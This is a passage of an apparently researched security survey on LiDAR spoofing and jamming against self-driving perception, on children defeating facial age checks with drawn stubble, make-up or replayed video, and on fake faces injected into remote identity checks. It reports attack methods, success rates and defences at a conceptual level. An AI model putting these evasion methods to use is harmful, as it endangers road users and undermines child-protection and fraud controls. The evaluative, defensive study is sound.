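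However, the VLP-16 was the only unit on which they could draw a chosen shape. Another old model fired two lasers at once, so its false points always came in pairs at the same distance. Each newer model had one of two features that manufacturers added to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other.

The more common feature is timing randomization, which varies the interval between pulses. An attacker has to know when the next pulse will leave to put a false point in a chosen place, so randomization scatters the points meant to form a fake car. One unit, the Livox Horizon, varied its interval by up to 300 nanoseconds, which by the formula above can shift a false point by up to 45 metres.

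The researchers modelled these errors and tested five detectors on 15 computer-generated scenes. Without randomization, the false car fooled the detectors in 80 to 100% of cases. With randomization, the average success rate fell to between 16 and 34%, depending on the detector.

The detector's training data mattered even more. Under randomization, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time against one detector design trained on the public nuScenes collection, but only 10% of the time against the same design trained on Apollo's data. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so a few false points could easily make it detect a nonexistent car, but hiding a real car was hard even with most of its points removed. Tuning a detector to resist one of these attacks may therefore make the other easier.

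The other feature, pulse fingerprinting, gives each pulse a pattern that the unit checks in the returning echo. The Hesai XT32 appears to send pulses in pairs and accept an echo only if the gap between them is right. Random false pulses sometimes matched the gap by chance, and 113 points got through. In the researchers' model, about 100 points of a false car were still enough for most detectors to register it, so fingerprinting reduced the success of adding an object by only 3% on average. It worked much better against attempts to remove a real car, because losing 100 points leaves most of the car visible.

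Timing randomization did not stop attacks that hide real objects. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues flooded the sensor with rapid pulses so that a false one coincided with nearly every measurement, whatever its timing. The resulting points hid real cars even though they landed at random distances and so could not form the shape of a fake one. In an outdoor test, five real cars disappeared from Apollo's detections for more than 10 seconds.

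The team then simulated a car driving towards a parked vehicle at 40 kilometres per hour, with ten runs for each condition. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision when the flooding began at each of two distances from the parked vehicle.

| LiDAR unit | Protection | Attack from 15 m | Attack from 18 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| VLP-32c | None | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
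| Helios | Timing randomization | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| XT32 | Fingerprinting | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Testing the detector alone would have been misleading for both protected units. Randomization in the Helios reduced the attack's success against detectors by 35% on average, yet the simulated car crashed as often as it did with the unprotected VLP-16. With the XT32, the attack still hid the vehicle from some detectors up to 32% of the time, but this never caused a crash, probably because the tracking software kept the hidden vehicle's position from one scan to the next.

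A more elaborate fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but eye safety limits the total laser power. Dividing the same energy among N pulses reduces a unit's range to roughly 1/√N of the original, so using four pulses per measurement would cut the range by about half.

### A car at 60 kilometres per hour

At a security conference in February 2025, the same groups presented *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues), which describes tests on a moving car. They built a roadside device that could find and follow a LiDAR from about 110 metres away. A person drove the car along a private road at 10 to 60 kilometres per hour, with four runs at each speed, while a pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane. They recorded the LiDAR data and checked whether a detector found the pedestrian.

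They attacked the Horizon, which has timing randomization, by flooding it as before. For the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting, they designed a stronger attack that uses partial knowledge of how the unit scans. The table gives the results at 60 kilometres per hour and how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: found without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: found without attack |
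|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

A car at 60 kilometres per hour needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. When nobody interfered, the detector always found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres, so the Horizon results are strong evidence that an attacker can hide a pedestrian until it is too late to stop. Speed made little difference to the results.

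The AT128 results are convincing only at longer range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector found the pedestrian 49% of the time without an attack, so a 50% success rate could be entirely due to ordinary misses. The researchers attribute the drop at close range to their device, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's light and so did not fire.

Even so, the stronger attack undermines the earlier result for fingerprinting. The XT32 was the model that had avoided every simulated crash, but in a test with nothing moving, the attack kept it from detecting a real car 12 metres away in 98% of scans over 15 seconds.

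The team also attacked a self-driving vehicle running the open-source system Autoware with a VLP-32c lidar. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car at up to 5 kilometres per hour. In another test, at up to 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

These tests cover the main steps of an attack separately. The fast car had a human driver, and the self-driving vehicle was slow and had an old sensor with neither protection. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues think causing a high-speed crash is very likely to be feasible, but they could not try it at their test site.

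### Attacks that bypass both protections

Timing randomization and fingerprinting help a sensor reject light from another laser, but they offer little help when the misleading light comes from the sensor itself. *MirrorDrift* (2026) describes an attack that uses a moving mirror to redirect the LiDAR's pulses, creating false points without a second laser. The attack targeted software that estimates a vehicle's position from its LiDAR data. With an AT128 LiDAR, the estimate was wrong by up to 6.03 metres.

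Electromagnetic interference can also fool a lidar unit, by disturbing its electronics instead of sending it false light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports tests on five commercial units. The interference could hide an object from 5 metres away, add more than 16,000 points to a VLP-16's data, and switch some units off.

Flooding is noticeable because it produces a region of random dots, which rarely occurs in normal driving. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues recommend that cars check for this pattern and slow down when they find it. Recovering the hidden scene is harder because, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the finished point cloud contains almost no information about the real objects. The paper proposes reconstructing them from the fuller light signal that the sensor receives before it calculates distances.

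A detector must also raise few false alarms in ordinary traffic. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two detectors for their own removal attack. One caught 91.2% of attacks and passed 82.5% of normal data, while the other caught every attack and passed 99.98% of normal data. If those rates apply to each scan, then with a LiDAR making ten scans a second, the first detector would raise a false alarm almost twice a second and the second about once every eight minutes.

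### Cars that also use cameras and radar

Many driving systems combine LiDAR with cameras, a technique called sensor fusion, and a camera image can conflict with a false LiDAR reading. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested eight perception programs, five of which used both sensors. When they added false LiDAR points without regard to the camera image, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against some of those five.

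The researchers then placed the false points in line with a real vehicle. A single camera image shows an object's direction but leaves its distance uncertain. If a real car is 40 metres ahead, false points at 10 metres in the same direction are still consistent with the image. All eight programs were vulnerable to this version. The researchers ran the large-scale tests on recorded road scenes with simulated false points, and studied the effects on driving in a simulator.

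Adding a camera did not reliably prevent removal either. In three programs that combined camera and LiDAR data, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that their attack reduced the detection rate by 43% to 76% without interfering with the camera. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, describes how removed points could lead to a collision, but its scenario requires LiDAR to dominate the combined result. Giving the camera more weight might avoid the crash, but it would make the system more vulnerable to attacks on cameras.

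An attacker might also deceive the camera and LiDAR at once. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted a false object into both sensors' data for 400 recorded scenes and fooled a perception program 85.5% of the time. They simulated the attack's effects without building the equipment, so their figure depends on the assumption that an attacker can line up the two deceptions.

None of these fusion experiments measured the effect of adding radar. The laser studies also do not establish how a commercial robotaxi would respond. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, for example, could not test the LiDARs in Waymo's robotaxis because those sensors are not on sale.

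### Interference on public roads

These studies document no malicious use of laser spoofing on public roads. The researchers who ran the 60-kilometre-per-hour tests say their equipment is costly, but they see no major technical obstacle to using it on public roads. Before publishing, they warned companies that use LiDAR in automated cars.

People already stop robotaxis by cheaper means than lasers. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who blocks Waymo cars with his own car and then traps them with traffic cones, which the cars treat as marking a no-go area. He has also egged Waymo cars around 30 times since September 2026, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. A cone can stop a car much as a false wall does, but it cannot replace a removal attack because it cannot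 hide a pedestrian.

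## Children's disguises and online age checks

Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required many websites and apps to use effective age checks to keep children from seeing the most harmful content. In December 2025, Australia became the first country to ban under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms, and a similar British ban is due to start in March 2027. Some children try to get past these checks. They have far less money and expertise than the researchers who attacked cars, but they can often try again, and their friends tell them what worked.

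The weakest way for a website to check age is self-declaration, in which the user ticks a box or types in a date of birth and the website doesn't verify the answer. Stronger methods include comparing a photo ID with a live picture of the user, or asking a bank for the age it has on record. In facial age estimation, users point a camera at their face and a model estimates how old they are. This doesn't require identifying them, so it suits people who have no documents or don't want to share them. But the estimate is based on appearance, so someone who can look older may get in.

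### From an estimated age to a decision

If f(x) is the age a model estimates from a face image x, and τ is the threshold the website has chosen, then

the user passes if f(x) ≥ τ and fails if f(x) < τ

Sarridis and colleagues, who ran the stubble experiment described earlier, found average errors of 3.2 to 9.0 years when seven models estimated age from unaltered photographs. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, puts the method's margin of error at a few years and reports that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, suggests backing the method up with a second check.

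With errors this large, many children just under the limit pass without a disguise. A website can make this rarer by setting a challenge age, a threshold some years above the legal limit. British shops do the same when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID.

An invented example shows what a challenge age can do. Suppose the legal limit is 16 and the model's errors follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of s years. For a person of age a whose disguise adds d years to the estimate,

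chance of passing = 1 − Φ((τ − a − d) ÷ s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table takes s as 3 years and d as 2.9 years, the average amount that drawn stubble added in the experiment by Sarridis and colleagues.

| Person | Passes with threshold 16 | Passes with threshold 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 12-year-old | 9% | 1% |
| 12-year-old with stubble | 36% | 9% |
| 14-year-old | 25% | 5% |
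| 14-year-old with stubble | 62% | 24% |
| 17-year-old | 63% | 25% |
| 20-year-old | 91% | 63% |
| 25-year-old | 99.9% | 98% |

Raising the threshold by three years cuts a 14-year-old's chance of passing from 25% to 5%, but adding stubble raises it back to 24%. The higher threshold also rejects more than a third of 20-year-olds, who then need another way to prove their age. Real errors are less regular than a bell curve, and a disguise affects some models far more than others.

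### Why stubble and lipstick work as cues

The stubble experiment showed that facial hair is a useful cue to age that a child can easily imitate. Make-up is a different kind of cue, which Sarridis and colleagues class among the features that can help a model predict the right label in its training photographs without being causally connected to that label.

Making a model ignore lipstick would probably lose little useful information, since lipstick is poor evidence of age, but making it ignore stubble would discard real information about young men who are old enough to pass. Ideally, a model would distinguish real stubble from drawn stubble, which most people can do at a glance.

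### The laboratory results

Sarridis and colleagues tested seven models. Three were built to estimate age from faces, two were general image models that other developers had adapted for the task, and two were general-purpose vision-language models, which they asked for the person's age. They took photographs from three public collections and used software to add stubble, a moustache, lipstick or eye make-up in the matching place on each child's face. The additions were deliberately crude, to resemble marker pen or ordinary cosmetics. Each altered photograph was otherwise identical to the original, so any change in the estimate came from the addition.

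The threshold was 13, a common minimum age on social media. The main measure was the flip rate, the share of correctly refused children who passed once the disguise was added. The researchers repeated the test with an image generator that produced more realistic disguises.

| Disguise | Average flip rate, drawn | Highest flip rate, drawn | Average change in estimated age, drawn | Average flip rate, realistic |
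|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubble or beard | 20.8% | 61.4% | +2.9 years | 36.3% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 39.5% | +1.6 years | 8.8% |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% | 22.4% | −0.2 years | 9.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 8.4% | +0.1 years | 15.7% |

The averages cover all seven models and all three collections, but the highest rates are for one model on one collection. The effect on a particular child can also differ from the average. For example, red lipstick got the six-year-old from the stubble experiment past five of the seven models, one more than stubble did.

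The drawn moustache had almost no overall effect. The models correctly placed an average of 87.9% of the children under 13 both with and without it. Some children's age estimates rose above the threshold, but about as many fell below it, and the flip rate counts only the rises. Almost any small change to a photograph will push a few borderline estimates over the threshold, so a flip rate of 2.5% is weak evidence that the moustache made children look older. One model, MiVOLO, became better at recognising children as underage when the moustache was added.

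News reports that a boy had fooled an age check with a fake moustache partly motivated the study. The results do not disprove the story. A moustache that a child draws carefully in front of a mirror may look more like the study's realistic version than its crude one. The realistic version flipped 15.7% of correct decisions.

The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of disguise. Drawn stubble flipped 42.5% to 61.4% of MiVOLO's correct decisions, depending on the collection, but at most 7.3% of the correct decisions made by LLaVA-1.6, one of the general-purpose models. Part of the difference may be due to how far each model's original estimates were from the threshold. On one collection, stubble raised the estimates of both LLaVA-1.6 and another model, MetaCLIP2, by an average of 1.5 years, but it flipped 7.3% of LLaVA-1.6's correct decisions and 23.6% of MetaCLIP2's. Without stubble,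 LLaVA-1.6 had correctly placed 98% of the children under 13, compared with 67.7% for MetaCLIP2, so LLaVA-1.6 probably had fewer borderline cases.

Disguises could fool even a model that judged age accurately from ordinary photographs. ViT-Age had an average error of 3.3 years, almost as low as LLaVA-1.6's 3.2, but stubble reversed 37.3% of ViT-Age's correct decisions on the same collection of photographs.

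These results come from tests of individual components, and Sarridis and colleagues leave open whether the errors would occur in a complete system. They did not test a commercial age check or ask a child to put on real make-up in front of a camera. They ran MiVOLO on faces alone, although it can also use an image of the body. Their experiment did not include a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the sensor, or other signals that a platform can use, such as account activity.

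The study could also understate what a child can do. It gives a separate rate for each disguise but not the share of children who could pass with at least one of the four. A child at home can try them all, combine them and change the lighting, unless the website limits the number of tries.

### Differences by sex and ethnicity

One of the photograph collections, FairFace, labels people by sex and ethnic group, which let the researchers compare how well disguises worked for different groups of children. Averaged over the seven models, drawn stubble flipped 24.0% of correct decisions for Indian children, 23.7% for Black children, 17.7% for White children and 13.9% for East Asian children. For lipstick, the rates ranged from 6.1% for East Asian children to 11.4% for Black children.

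All four disguises worked slightly better on girls. The clearest gap was for eye make-up, which flipped 4.8% of correct decisions for girls and 2.4% for boys. For lipstick, the rates were 10.2% and 7.8%. The gaps for stubble (1.3 percentage points) and the moustache (0.1) are too small to support a firm conclusion, especially as the researchers give no margins of error for these comparisons.

A higher flip rate for a group means that a disguise is more likely to get a child in that group past the check, so the check protects those children less. The experiment does not show which groups of adults a check wrongly refuses most often. Those could be different groups, because a model that tends to overestimate a group's ages lets in more of its children but refuses fewer of its adults.

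### How many children use disguises

*The Online Safety Act*, a 2026 report by the British online safety charity Internet Matters, found that 32% of children had bypassed an age check and that 46% thought the checks were easy to bypass. According to Farrant's *Children are drawing moustaches on their faces to fool online age checks*, the survey covered 1,270 children aged 9 to 16, and the 32% had bypassed a check in the previous two months.

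The moustache story comes from a mother who said that her 12-year-old son had drawn a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil and that the check had then put his age at 15. The survey did not measure the use of drawn facial hair, but a reader could easily conclude that the trick is common because the charity's summary mentions it in the same sentence as the 32%. The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), which represents companies that sell age checks, asked the charity about this. According to AVPA's *Response to Internet Matters report*, the charity confirmed that facial hair had come up only in its focus groups, of which there were seven.

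The same response lists the methods that the survey did count, none of which requires fooling a model that analyses faces. The most common was a false date of birth, which 13% of children reported. Another 9% had used someone else's login, 8% someone else's device and 7% a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

A larger survey for the UK government gives a rough idea of how common disguises are. In May 2026, BMG Research questioned 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 through online panels and weighted the answers to represent children across the UK. *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026) reports that 39% had got around an age check of some kind, and another 14% had tried and failed. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 28% had succeeded, compared with 43% of older children.

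Most of this involved self-declaration. Of all the children surveyed, 24% had pretended to be someone old enough to pass. When the researchers asked this group how they had done it, the most common answer was a false date of birth, at 45%. Another 11% had used a relative's identification and 5% someone else's. Only 6% had used altered images or a disguise. As a share of all children, that is

24% × 6% ≈ 1.4%

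or about one child in 70.

This estimate is rough. The question about methods was open and optional, and many children did not answer it. Even if all 582 children who had pretended to be older had answered, the 6% would be only about 35 children. The category also includes altered images, so it does not show how many children changed their own appearance. Children may not want to admit to using a trick, particularly because most of them received the survey from a parent, who had answered the first part.

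The 1.4% also depends on how many children encounter face scans, since a child can enter a false birthday without a disguise. In the BMG survey, 26% of children had come across facial age estimation. If everyone who used a disguise or altered image was trying to fool such a check, they make up 5% to 6% of the children who had encountered one. That share could change as more websites adopt face scans. The survey does not report how many disguises failed, so the share is not an attack success rate.

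Children can also avoid a check by choosing a different service, which is easier than any disguise. BMG found that 53% had deliberately done this, choosing a website, app or game that had no check or one that was easy to get around. Among those who had encountered facial age estimation, 73% thought it was effective at keeping out people their age, compared with only 50% for self-declaration among those who had entered a date of birth.

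### Tricks under the Australian ban

Surveys like these record little about what children do in front of the camera. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail from five focus groups with 15 Australians aged 12 to 16, held in the first months of the country's ban. A 14-year-old boy said he had passed Snapchat's face scan by doing it in the dark, looking serious and sucking in his cheeks. A 16-year-old said he had shown his own face when the app asked his younger sister to prove her age. Some stories were second-hand, including one about a child who had supposedly passed wearing a Santa beard.

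The tricks exploit different weaknesses. A false beard or poor lighting causes errors in the model's age estimate. When an older brother does the scan, the model may estimate his age correctly, but he is not the person who will use the account, so better age estimation would not help. One boy described a third method, holding up a phone that was playing a video of another person's face scan. This is a presentation attack, in which someone shows the sensor something false, and liveness checks are designed to catch it.

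The focus groups involved fifteen volunteers recruited through school newsletters, so they cannot show how often these tricks work. People also tend to retell successes more than failures, and one 13-year-old said she had not tried a face scan because she knew she would not look old enough. The focus groups are better evidence of how the tricks spread. The children had learned about them from friends, online searches and social media, and several could describe methods they had not used. In the British survey by BMG Research, 59% of children who had got around a check had learned how from friends. Knowing which tricks worked for other people reduces the number of tries an attacker needs.

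Many of the Australian children had not needed a trick. Some were never asked to prove their age. Others lost an account but could log in again a few days later, or opened a new one with a false birthday. *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes similar results from a test by people who had helped design the country's age-check system. They opened 50 accounts and gave their age as 16, the minimum allowed. Nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof.

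By contrast, the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which the Australian government had commissioned before the ban, concluded in its 2025 final report that age checks could work privately, efficiently and effectively. Nansen and colleagues point out that an organisation from the age-check industry prepared that report, and that its conclusion fits poorly with what the children told them. But the children's accounts do not necessarily contradict the trial. A trial can show that a product works when a platform uses it properly, and if a platform never scans a child's face, that child's access is not evidence that face scans can be fooled.

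Figures from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also need careful interpretation. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports on a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15 in March and April 2026. The survey found that 42.1% had an account on at least one restricted platform, down from 52.4% just before and around the start of the ban, but 81.5% had used such a platform in the previous four weeks.

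The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) says that weak age checks let most under-16s keep their accounts. The 81.5% figure alone would not prove this, because the law restricts accounts, and children can watch some videos on TikTok and YouTube without one. The fall in account ownership, about a fifth of the original share, comes closer to measuring the ban's effect, but it cannot separate the effect of age checks from that of parents, publicity or children leaving by choice. None of these figures shows how many children fooled a face scan.

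### The industry's reply

The AVPA argues that the British findings reflect poor deployment, not a basic weakness in the technology. It says that when a false date of birth works, this shows only that the website has no real age check. If a drawn moustache or a video game character fools a face scan, the association says, the website has installed a substandard product that would fail certification. It recommends proper liveness detection, a limit on repeated tries, new checks on existing accounts and continued monitoring of how users behave.

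The surveys support the first part of this argument, since most of the children who got around a check had simply lied about their age. The Australian test, in which nine platforms asked for no proof, also fits it. The argument about liveness detection is less convincing. Testers evaluate such checks mainly with fakes such as photographs, masks and replayed videos, and a good check should reject a video game character. But a child with a drawn moustache is a live person, so a check that looks only for signs of life would correctly accept the child, and the age estimate could still be wrong. To stop this trick, the software would also have to detect make-up or be less influenced by it.

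Limits on repeated tries would stop a child from working through a dozen disguises until one succeeds, though they would not make any particular disguise less convincing. The limit has to apply to the person or device, not just the account, because children in the Australian focus groups opened new accounts.

The association offers no test results showing how often certified products resist disguises, and its members have a commercial interest in the answer. The study by Sarridis and colleagues cannot settle the dispute either, because it tested models that anyone can download. In a direct test, volunteers of known ages would wear real disguises and go through the complete checks of several commercial products, with as many tries as real users get.

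Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) concludes that age checks work when companies implement them properly, but that no single method removes the risk of circumvention. Ofcom favours several layers of protection, including some in app stores and on devices. It does not accept age inference, which estimates a user's age from activity on the platform, as a way to enforce a minimum age. By the time a platform has gathered enough activity to make an estimate, the child has already been using it.

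### Training models to ignore disguises

Sarridis and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust. They kept each original model unchanged and trained a small extra classifier on the features it extracts from a face. The training photographs included some correctly labelled disguised children, so that the classifier could learn to recognise children despite disguises such as stubble. This is similar to the adversarial training described earlier, except that the images were altered by a fixed procedure instead of a search for the worst case.

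Including even a few disguised photographs in the training data helped. When they made up 1% of the underage examples, the classifier built on MiVOLO recognised 59.2% of children under the disguise that fooled it most after ordinary training, and 93.0% after training with a method called BPA. BPA automatically groups similar faces and gives extra weight to groups that do not fit the usual pattern, such as children with stubble. With BPA, the flip rate for stubble was 3.7%, about 31 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

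The same software drew the disguises for training and testing, so the result does not show how the classifier would handle a real eyebrow pencil, a Santa beard or a dark room. The test photographs also showed only children, so a classifier that refused everyone would have scored 100%. Sarridis and colleagues do not report how the new classifiers treated young adults with real stubble, who are the people most likely to be wrongly refused if a model gives too little weight to facial hair as a sign of age.

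### The cost to people who are old enough

Wrongful refusals receive much less attention than children's tricks. For their first experiment, Sarridis and colleagues took 500 photographs of children and 500 of older people from each collection, but they used the photographs of older people only to calculate average errors and gave no false reject rate. Without that rate, readers cannot tell whether a model that catches more children is better at judging age or just estimates lower ages for everybody.

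The British ban will make this question more pressing, because many adults will also have to prove they are over 16. Stanciuc reports that platforms may infer some adults' ages from their past activity, but the rest will need one of the four methods Ofcom has approved: photo ID matching, bank records, a digital identity service or facial age estimation. The government plans to decide by the end of 2026 which checks to require.

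Most adults who fail a face scan will be inconvenienced and lose some privacy, because they will have to show a document that the scan was supposed to make unnecessary. Failing could be a bigger obstacle for 16- and 17-year-olds. They are close to the threshold, so a face scan will often misclassify them, and they cannot use credit cards or other checks that only prove a person is 18. Ofcom estimates that about 94% of them have some form of photo ID and about 90% have a bank account. In the invented example above, a challenge age of 19 turned away three-quarters of 17-year-olds. If those without photo ID failed at the same rate as the rest, between 4% and 5% of all 17-year-olds would fail the scan and have no photo ID.

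## Fake faces and cloned voices at remote identity checks

Someone who fails a facial age scan may have to photograph an ID card and take a selfie. Banks and government offices use the same procedure to confirm the identity of applicants they never meet. This is harder than estimating age because the service must establish that the face belongs to the person named on the ID and that this person is really in front of the camera. Attackers also have more to gain than children trying to pass an age check, since a successful fake can let them open a bank account in someone else's name.

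### The steps of a check

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides a remote identity check into three parts. The first uses a photograph of the user's identity document to decide whether the document is genuine. Some services also read the document's chip, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). In the second part, the user takes a selfie, which goes through a liveness check. A passive liveness check uses only the pictures it receives, while an active one requires the user to perform an action, such as blinking or turning their head. In the third part, face recognition software compares the selfie with the portrait on the document.

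An attacker can introduce a false face at two points. A presentation attack puts a mask, a photograph or a screen in front of a working camera. A video injection attack replaces the camera's signal with false video before it reaches the software. Either kind of fake has to pass both the liveness check and the face match. A mask that looks alive but resembles the wrong person should pass the liveness check and fail the face match.

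Genuine users have to pass every step too, so small error rates add up. If the three parts wrongly refuse shares a, b and c of genuine users, and their errors are independent, then

chance of a wrongful refusal = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

If the three steps of a check wrongly rejected 10%, 5% and 1% of genuine users (hypothetical rates), about 15% of genuine users would fail the check. This gives operators a reason to make each step lenient.

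### The Shanghai tax-invoice fraud

China's tax authority uses official invoices to track payments and catch tax evasion. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes a case that Shanghai prosecutors announced in January 2021. A criminal group had bought personal data and high-definition photographs of faces on the black market and used them to get past the identity check on a government-run platform. The group's shell company could then issue fake invoices to clients. The platform accepted prepared video as if it came from a live camera, so this was a video injection attack.

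The two people prosecuted had operated since 2018, and the fake invoices totaled 500 million yuan, about 76 million US dollars. Zhu reports in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* that both received prison sentences and that fines reached 70,000 yuan. The 500 million yuan is the face value of the invoices, not the tax lost or the group's profit. It is also a poor guide to how often the identity check failed, because one false registration could support many invoices.

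A more recent conviction involved far less money. The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), an AI-generated summary in its AI incident monitor, describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people. He used face-swapping software to get past a financial platform's facial recognition, entered 23 accounts and stole 15,996 yuan. He received a four-and-a-half-year sentence.

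A face check may also be only one of several defences that fail. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes a Beijing woman who lost 430,000 yuan in June 2021. A caller posing as a police officer persuaded her to move her money into a newly opened bank account, which scammers then emptied. She said facial recognition was supposed to verify the transfer. Better face recognition might have stopped the theft at the last step, after the scammers had already deceived her.

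These cases prove that such fraud happens, but not how common it is. Courts see only fraud that has been noticed, traced and prosecuted, and calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a proposal for an international standard, cites examples from the news and research as evidence that the threat is real, but these can't provide a rate either.

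Many companies that sell identity checks have reported a rise in injection attacks, according to ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*. These companies profit when customers worry about such attacks. They also count only the attacks they detect, so their numbers can rise when a company improves its detector or gains customers, even if each service faces no more attacks than before.

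### Error rates for attacks and for genuine users

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test and report on liveness checks, and defines two main error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the software accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it mistakes for attacks. In plainer terms, they are the miss rate and the refusal rate. They resemble the false accept and false reject rates described earlier, but cover only the liveness step.

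The standard requires a separate miss rate for each type of attack. An invented test of 1,000 attacks shows why:

| Type of attack | Attacks | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Photograph on a screen | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Paper mask | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Custom-made mask | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| All attacks | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% |

The overall miss rate is the average of the separate rates, weighted by the share of the test that the tester gives each type of attack. Adding another 1,000 printed photographs to this test would lower the overall rate to about 1.7% without making the product any safer. An attacker who can afford the custom-made mask would still succeed 95% of the time.

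A stricter threshold for passing the check catches more attacks but refuses more genuine users. The share of attacks missed therefore means little unless the tester also reports the share of genuine users refused at the same threshold.

### NIST's test of liveness software

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports a test of 82 passive liveness programs from 45 developers. NIST, the US standards agency, ran each program on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine people, most of them still photographs. It kept the images secret so that developers could not train on them.

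The table gives the results for impersonation, in which the attacker tries to pass as someone else. Each program's threshold was set to refuse 1% of genuine images. NIST named only the types of attack that several developers could detect well.

| Type of attack | Attack images | Missed by best program | Missed by tenth-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph on paper or a screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
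| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% |

The best program differed from one type of attack to another. One entry from the Spanish company Alice Biometrics missed none of the ordinary photograph attacks and 1% of the silicone masks, but 10.8% of type 7 attacks and 56% of type 4. It missed about 12% across those four types together.

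The zoomed images came from the same photograph attacks, cropped to remove the attacker's hands and the edge of the paper or screen. Error rates rose for every program, which suggests that the programs had partly relied on the hands and edges. These are useful signs of an attack, but an attack need not show them. An age estimator that relies on stubble has the same weakness.

A 0% miss rate is also weaker evidence when the test is small. If a program's true miss rate is 3/n, it has about a 5% chance of missing none of n independent attacks. Zero misses among 207 images of silicone masks is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. The uncertainty is greater if many of the images show the same few masks.

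Stricter thresholds rejected more genuine images, by widely varying amounts. A program from the Korean company Kakao Brain missed 7% of type 1 attacks when set to reject 1% of genuine images. When set to miss only 1% of those attacks, it rejected 10.5% of genuine images. For type 4 attacks, even the best program at a 1% miss rate rejected 20% of genuine images.

Ngan and colleagues added together the scores of four of the more accurate programs, and the combined score did better than the best single program on every type of impersonation attack. Many programs also did better with video than with a single image, but only 79 impersonation attacks had both. Kakao Brain's program did worse with video, missing 4% of these attacks instead of 1%, a difference of only about two attacks.

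### Homeland Security's tests with volunteers

The US Department of Homeland Security has brought volunteers into a test facility in Maryland to use identity checks on ordinary smartphones. Such scenario tests are closer to real use than NIST's programs, which did not involve live users, though the volunteers are paid and the attackers are not real fraudsters.

Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* summarises the first series, which tested each step separately:

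- For the document step, 12 systems examined 1,000 real US identity cards and 1,000 fakes. Their performance depended on which state had issued the card and which phone took the picture. The department recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%.
- For the face match, 16 systems compared selfies with identity documents. Nine recognised the right person more than 99% of the time, while the worst never did. Impostors of the same demographic group as their target succeeded ten times as often as random ones.
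- For liveness, 660 people used six active and 15 passive systems, and testers made more than 1,200 attacks. Two systems of each kind stopped every attack. Against printed photographs and screens, the median miss rate was 2%, but one system missed 88%.

Active checks were hard for many genuine users. The median active system accepted 85% of genuine users, and the worst accepted 41%. Error rates were 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over. The median passive system made no errors with genuine users, though the worst accepted only 62% of them.

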